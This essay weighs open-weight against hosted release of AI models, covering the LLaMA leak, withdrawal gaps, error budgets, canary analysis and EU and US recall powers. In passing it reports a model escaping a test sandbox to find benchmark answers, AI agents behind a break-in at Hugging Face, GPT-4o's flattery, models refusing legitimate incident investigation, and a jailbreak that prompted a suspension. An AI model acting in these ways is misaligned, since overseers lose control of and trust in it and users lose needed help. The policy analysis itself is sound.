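| Monitoring | Each host can monitor its own customers, but nobody sees what happens on private copies |
| Isolation and fallback | Available to whoever runs the copy |

Isolation and fallback are the controls least weakened by releasing a model's weights. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep it off the internet, limit which records it can access and have a second model ready. These steps reduce accidents when operators want to avoid accidents, but they don't stop someone from downloading the same model and using it to attack the hospital. Releasing the weights therefore weakens protection against misuse more than protection against accidents.

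The best open models are so large that the companies hosting them have some practical control over their use. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most people have to use a copy on someone else's servers. Licenses can also give developers some legal control. TechInformed reports that certain businesses selling access to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, need a separate agreement with Moonshot, though companies using the model internally do not.

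A developer that found a serious fault could therefore ask the main hosts to take the model down. That would stop many ordinary users but not an attacker who had kept a copy and could rent the hardware to run it. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face shows 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions that need less memory. Many downloads are probably repeats, but if only one in a hundred left a lasting copy, more than 4,000 copies would remain. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also decreases over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models' performance within a year.

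### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights only to approved researchers under a noncommercial license. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already passing the files directly to one another.

Vetting recipients is a weak protection because a single leak can end the developer's control over the weights. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% for 50 recipients and 63% for 1,000. Project Glasswing, by contrast, gave selected organizations early access to a hosted model, so Anthropic could cut them off in June 2026. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care when partners hold the weights.

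In March 2023, a group at Stanford University retrained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, called the result Alpaca and put a demonstration online. The group closed the demonstration within about a week, citing its cost and weak filters. Users immediately lost access, but anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could still build something similar.

The LLaMA leak showed that a developer can lose control of a restricted release within days. No catastrophe followed, and Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023. But LLaMA was far weaker than current models, so the leak provides little evidence about how dangerous open weights are.

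### The case for independent copies

Losing central control also has advantages. One government letter ended all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in about a day, but a letter could not end all use of a model running on thousands of unconnected machines. When one host has an outage, copies elsewhere keep working, and a customer can change hosts without changing models. In Perrow's terms, these are substitutes that nobody had to plan in advance.

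The customer also decides when to change versions. AISI describes open weights as a dependable base that providers can't alter or retire. People who grieved for GPT-4o could have kept using it if OpenAI had published its weights, and a business that built its routines around a model's quirks could take a year to test the next one. This is the kind of slack Perrow wanted, and it doesn't depend on a provider's promise of 60 days' notice.

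Outsiders can study an open model in ways that a hosted one doesn't allow, and can repair it without waiting for the developer. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Open models also help when a provider's safeguards block legitimate work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after leading American models declined to help.

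Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue's argument holds best for defenders with skilled staff, such as Hugging Face.

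Copies of a released model have independent outages, but their mistakes are correlated because they share the same weights. Bianchi and colleagues add that easy access increases the number of groups that would have to become highly dependable, which makes it less likely that all of them will.

The clearest drawback of releasing weights is that the developer can't recall them if a fault comes to light afterward. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, 2026. In August the model drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot trained a successor, but it couldn't take K3 away from people who already had it.

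Customers with their own copy of a model's weights thus depend less on the provider and are safer from outages, retirements and sudden legal orders. But the public is less safe if the model has a fault or a dangerous skill, because the provider can't recall it. A company can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by using a hosted model for daily work and keeping an open one as a fallback. It also has more suppliers outside China to choose from, since Mistral, in France, released the weights of Large 4 in October and Amazon released those of Ergo on December 1.

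### Where users went during the suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 was good publicity for open weights. Z.ai said that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment." *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the next trading day. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in the article, expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States.

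Evidence that users actually moved is much thinner. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracks traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 during the second of these four weeks:

| Share of traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
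| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent combined | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and the daily figures fit that launch better than the suspension. Z.ai's traffic was below its usual level from June 13 to 15, when Fable 5 was already unavailable, and jumped on the day of the launch. The zeros the post reports for Z.ai are also wrong, because its own daily figures put Z.ai at nearly 2% of traffic in early June.

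The five Chinese suppliers' combined share fell from 67.6% to 65.8%, so Z.ai seems to have gained mainly at the expense of the other four. That share should have risen if people had left Anthropic for Chinese models in general. Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out, because OpenRouter as a whole had grown.

Switching models on OpenRouter also doesn't give a customer the independence that makes open weights attractive, because the customer still reaches a hosted copy through a shared router. To measure moves toward independence, researchers would need to know how many companies began running their own copies or signed contracts with a second host, and whether they continued after July 1.

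### What a developer can do before publishing

Most corrections are impossible after the weights are released, so a developer has to find the faults first. One way is to host the model for a while before publishing the weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on July 16, 11 days before the planned release of its weights. In that interval, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a small company network without human help.

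Moonshot published the weights anyway. One argument for release was that K3 was well behind the best American models. It gained full control of a target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while those models did so in 20 on average. Another was that the simulated network had no active defenders. But a hosted stage protects the public only if a bad result can stop the next stage, and Moonshot had announced the release date before the institutes finished.

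Z.ai used a similar stage for GLM-5.3 in August. The model's hacking skills had grown faster than the company expected, so Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro from October 23, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on November 5. Two weeks is enough to catch common, visible faults, but attackers can wait until the weights are released.

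Testing the model as released isn't enough, because other people will modify it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that these versions did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. They added at most a little to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

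This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, but the company has to guess the most effective modification anyone will ever make, using only the methods available at release. If the company hosts the model instead, it can test again and revise its decision whenever methods improve.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model learns less of it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. They outperformed safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten and did no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could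 still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so an agent with a search tool could recover some of what the filter had removed. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3.

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, with a smaller effect. Constantin reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the filtered model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version and 33.3% for the older K3. Without filtering, the extra training would therefore have added about 57 percentage points, and filtering reduced that gain by less than ten points.

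Two differences may explain the weaker result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the filter couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A filter can more easily keep rare facts about pathogens out of a model than a general ability to find mistakes in code.

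The remaining approach is to build safeguards that survive modification. Tamirisa and colleagues' *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported protections that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Qi and colleagues then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the tests could make such protections fail. These safeguards are hard to rely on for a permanent release because designers have to anticipate every later attack, and a single success is enough to defeat them. The US Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, warns that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist trick prompts (CAISI, 2026).

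### How long withdrawal withholds an ability

Open weights also limit what a company achieves by withdrawing a hosted model. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by m months and a company withdraws a model t months after launch, an open model with similar abilities should appear about m − t months after the withdrawal. The withdrawal withholds those abilities only until then, so it achieves less the longer the company waits.

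Estimates of m depend on the skill and the test:

| Published | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall ability since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

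Other estimates of how far open models trail the frontier are longer. The US government puts DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers can train toward public tests, in which case the private figure is the better guide to real work.

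The newest open models may have narrowed the overall gap. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 55, above the 53 of Claude Fable 5.1, which was less than eight weeks old. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. But a model with a high overall score may still be worse at hacking. K3 had beaten Fable 5 at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a week before the government institutes found K3 far behind in exploiting software.

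For Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended three days after launch, t is almost zero. By the October estimate for hacking, an open model of similar skill would arrive between early December 2026 and early January 2027. The date differs even between closely related skills. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's June model. On a test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's model.

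Such forecasts assume that the gap will stay about the same, but researchers measure it from past results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the time since the first closed model reached the open model's score. By that method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June because it matched GPT-5.4, although Fable 5 was already well ahead of both. AISI cautions that its own estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

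Withdrawing a hosted model early might also lengthen the gap. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on another model's answers. If open developers depend on distillation, they would have little to learn from a hosted model withdrawn after three days, and the gap would be longer than m months.

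Sometimes withdrawing a model withholds nothing because the ability is already public. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report on Fable 5, and Anthropic found that it could also identify the same software flaws. According to Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, Moonshot happened to release K2.7 Code on June 12, the day of the government's order.

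Anthropic's tests covered only the behavior Amazon had described, so they don't show that K2.7 could replace Fable 5, let alone Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If officials feared that a wider bypass might follow, the relevant gap was the one in those greater skills, which was months long.

The time limit applies to abilities, which another developer can reproduce, much more than to faults, which usually belong to particular weights. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, an open model already offered comparable abilities. The larger gpt-oss model, published two days earlier, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129. Users still missed GPT-4o's manner, which no open model had copied. Similarly, OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 removed a particular kind of flattery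 from ChatGPT, and progress in open models did not bring it back. For the accidents that concerned Perrow, control of a hosted model remains valuable even when open models soon match its abilities.

When the danger is something a model can do, the months mainly help defenders who can repair their systems in time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai can't withdraw downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, but Firefox's developers can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

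## Who decides to halt or withdraw a model?

A company that hosts a model can slow its release or switch it off, but somebody has to decide to. OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and the Patriot battery at Dhahran lacked a software correction that specialists had already written. Even when the people in charge are reluctant, it might work for a company to set a limit in advance and stop releases whenever its product exceeds that limit, or for a government to order the company to stop.

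### Error budgets

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets such a limit for an imaginary phone game. The target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, so a million requests in four weeks would give the game a budget of 1,000 errors. If errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts every change except emergency repairs and security fixes until the game meets its target again. The rule applies to changes because they cause roughly 70% of outages.

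Suppose a new version fails on 2% of about 36,000 requests a day. The roughly 700 daily errors use up the budget in a day and a half, and nobody has to persuade a manager that the version is dangerous. But the errors stay in the count for four weeks, even if engineers roll the version back immediately. A fault that lasted less than two days can therefore block new features for most of a month, which gives people a strong reason to look for a way around the rule.

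Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide to setting reliability targets, gives ownership of the target to someone with the power to trade reliability against new features, normally the product manager, or the chief technology officer in a small company. Product managers, developers and reliability engineers must all agree to the error budget policy, which sets out what happens when a service has used up the unreliability its target allows. If the budget runs out and some of them think a halt is inappropriate, they renegotiate the policy. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze on new features a last resort and suggests alternatives, such as agreeing to spend more time on reliability.

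Another Google policy relies openly on judgment. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, describe four steps:

| What has happened | What the reliability engineers do |
|---|---|
| An automatic alert shows that the target is at risk | Deal with the fault |
| They conclude that they need help | Call in the developers |
| The 30-day budget is spent and the cause is unknown | Block releases |
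| The 90-day budget is spent and the cause is unknown | Ask executives for more engineers |

In Tipton and Bramley's first scenario, half of all requests fail for an hour. If the error budget allows 0.1% of requests to fail each month, that hour uses 70% of it, and ordinary background errors use the rest. Releases still continue if the engineers know the cause and judge it unlikely to recur. Tipton and Bramley explain that the policy deliberately favors development speed.

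Another scenario shows that a budget can run out too late for a rollback. A faulty change raises the error rate to 0.15%, which uses up the 30-day budget on day 20. By then the developers have tried one repair that failed and shipped so many other changes on top of the faulty one that going back is impractical. An AI company that waited for complaints to reach a monthly limit could have the same problem, because customers would meanwhile have adapted their products to the new version.

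### Automatic comparison

Comparing versions during a gradual rollout can catch a fault sooner. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared service that Google built to do this. The rollout software applies a change to a small part of a product and calls the service, which compares that part with an unchanged part, using at least five minutes of data, and returns "pass" or "fail." A single failed check normally fails the whole change. The rollout software can then continue the rollout, reverse it or alert a person.

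The designers left out any measure of confidence so that the rollout software would have nothing to interpret. The service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, far too many for managers to review. Davidovič and Beyer think it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they struggled to measure its value because nobody can observe a prevented outage.

Some teams ignored a "fail" result and released a broken version anyway. The service also adjusts what it counts as normal for each product, so that it doesn't keep blocking harmless changes. If a team keeps retrying a dangerous change, the service eventually counts its effects as normal and passes it. This resembles the gradual acceptance of risk at NASA before the Challenger accident, except that the software's standards loosen along with the engineers'.

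### Counting bad behavior

Automatic rules work best when failures are easy to count. Bad answers produce no error code, so people or another model must score them, and both make mistakes.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful. A scoring model catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The share of answers it flags is

0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.009%

If a new version doubles the number of harmful answers, the flagged share rises only to about 1.018%. The company would need to score about 20 million answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, a small change in the model's style could change the number of false alarms by more than this difference. People could check the flagged answers, but fewer than one in a hundred would be harmful.

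Adding more measures makes false alarms more likely. If a company runs 12 independent checks and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a harmless version has a 46% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a check that often gives false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence for each alarm would reduce false alarms, but the company would then miss more real faults.

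A threshold can't catch a fault that improves the metrics, as flattery did in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update. A company could also adopt a rule that a tester's objection stops a launch until someone outside the product team has answered it. This rule would depend on testers' judgment and willingness to speak up, but managers could no longer override an objection just because ratings were good. It therefore seems sensible to stop a release when its metrics are bad, but never to approve one on good metrics alone.

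### The European Union's power to recall models

Companies can't rewrite the EU's AI Act as they can their own rules. Its *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." Under the Act, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching more customers, while recall takes it out of service for those who already have it. Neither would do much about copies of an open-weight model on private computers.

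The Commission can back these requests with fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

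The Act sets a more specific condition for asking a provider to reduce a risk than for asking it to withdraw a model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A withdrawal request need only be necessary and appropriate. However, a recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives providers the procedural rights in EU product law. Under that law, authorities must state their exact grounds and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, though they can act faster in an emergency. The American order that suspended Fable 5 gave Anthropic no details and no time to respond.

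These powers have been in force since August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known cases of these powers being used to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

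The European Commission seems to prefer persuasion. In its published answers to questions about the Act, it calls technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice." During a formal dialogue, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This may correct a fault with less disruption than a recall, but it requires officials who can judge whether a commitment is strong enough. Lawfare cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which considered the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

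### California's two laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the bill did not become law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training, the model and any modified versions under its control. The developer would also have had to write down when it would do so and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

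The bill required developers to prepare for a shutdown but largely let them choose the conditions that would trigger one. It did not require them to shut down copies outside their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to release a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

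SB 53 can still give an internal halting rule some legal force, because a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework contains a clear threshold for stopping a release, the state's attorney general can sue over a breach. But the developer writes the threshold and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A vague framework is harder to break, so the law may encourage developers to promise little. For the largest developers, $1 million is also small compared with the cost of delaying a flagship model.

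### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave US federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models." A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select those partners.

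BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order limits only the period before trusted partners receive the model, not how long they may have it before the public does.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval, but another section preserves agencies' authority under existing law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

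### GPT-5.6

The agencies still had more than a month to finish the arrangement when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. On June 26, the company gave a small group of partners access to the three models in the series: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company limited the release at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not name the partners publicly. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, citing Bloomberg, puts their number at about 20.

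OpenAI objected to making this "the long-term default." It argued that the process kept its best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the delay because it thought doing so was the surest way to get a broad release within weeks. Meanwhile, it helped the government develop a repeatable process.

OpenAI's own threshold would not have required it to withhold Sol. The model found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's own reason for still phasing the release was that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

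The restricted stage lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (The News International, 2026) reports that on July 7 OpenAI announced a public launch and began widening the preview worldwide. The models became publicly available on July 9 in ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the API.

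It remains disputed who decided to stagger the GPT-5.6 rollout. *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026) describes a reported memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that the government neither required nor granted permission, and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies."

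OpenAI would have found a request from the administration hard to refuse, even if the official is right about the law, because the same administration had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. An informal process like this also lets each side say the other made the decision, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad one.

A review before launch can also come too late, because a model can do harm before release. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model was behind most of the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

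### Anthropic's proposal

Even on the day of the suspension, Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was "grounded in technical facts." In its statement, OpenAI asked for a repeatable process but not for a power to block releases.

The positions overlap in practice. Once Fable 5 was due to return, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with that model's safeguards. It also proposed a voluntary industry standard as a first step toward regulation.

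The standard would address a gap that the suspension exposed, which was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
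- how easily others can find it.

Someone must decide how much each score counts. The bypass that led to the suspension, for example, would score low on the first two points by Anthropic's account, but it took little skill to use. If the companies set the weights, they will largely determine when the government may stop them. If officials set them, companies will want to see the evidence behind each decision, some of which may be secret.

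### Has the dependence on culture gone or moved?

A control can work without a willing organization, which gives some support to the view that rules can make a developer's attitude irrelevant. Google's rollout software can automatically reverse a change after a failed comparison, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under an order it thought was wrong.

The other reading is that rules merely transfer the problem to other people. A product manager can set a loose target, and a team can retry a change until it passes the software's checks. Officials can act on weak evidence or hesitate despite strong evidence. Perrow thought regulators tended to yield to the industries they oversee, so he would not have expected them to be more careful than the companies.

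Moving a decision to an earlier date or to an official can still improve it. People who set a limit months before a launch are under less pressure than those who must cancel one tomorrow, and an official loses no sales when a model is late. Where software can count the failures, such as crashes, rules seem to remove much of the daily dependence on people's habits. For flattery, deception or help with hacking, the second reading fits better so far, because somebody still has to judge what the model did and how much it matters. A regulator who makes that judgment needs some of the habits that high reliability researchers recommend to companies, such as looking for its own mistakes and listening to specialists.

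### Records that would distinguish the two

A few famous cases can't settle the matter, because they leave out the occasions when someone quietly raised a limit or ignored a warning. Researchers would need a record of ordinary decisions, containing:

- who set each limit, when, and every later change to it
- every time a model crossed a limit, including in internal tests and repeated attempts
- what happened next, how quickly, and who approved any exception
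- the evidence and legal basis for each government request or order, and what later tests found
- harmful releases that never crossed a limit.

If rules have replaced safety culture, crossing a limit should halt a flagship model about as often as a minor update, whatever the company's safety record. If the decision still depends on culture, now the culture of the people who set and enforce the limits, we would expect companies to loosen limits before important launches and grant exceptions mainly for their most profitable products. We would also expect government orders to depend more on which officials are in charge than on the test results.

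Suppose developers stop 90% of minor updates that cross a limit but only 50% of flagship launches that do. Researchers would need roughly 20 to 25 crossings of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A single company might take many years to make that many flagship launches, so several companies would have to contribute their records. SB 53 already requires developers to publish and explain changes to their frameworks, but not to list the times they considered stopping a release and went ahead.
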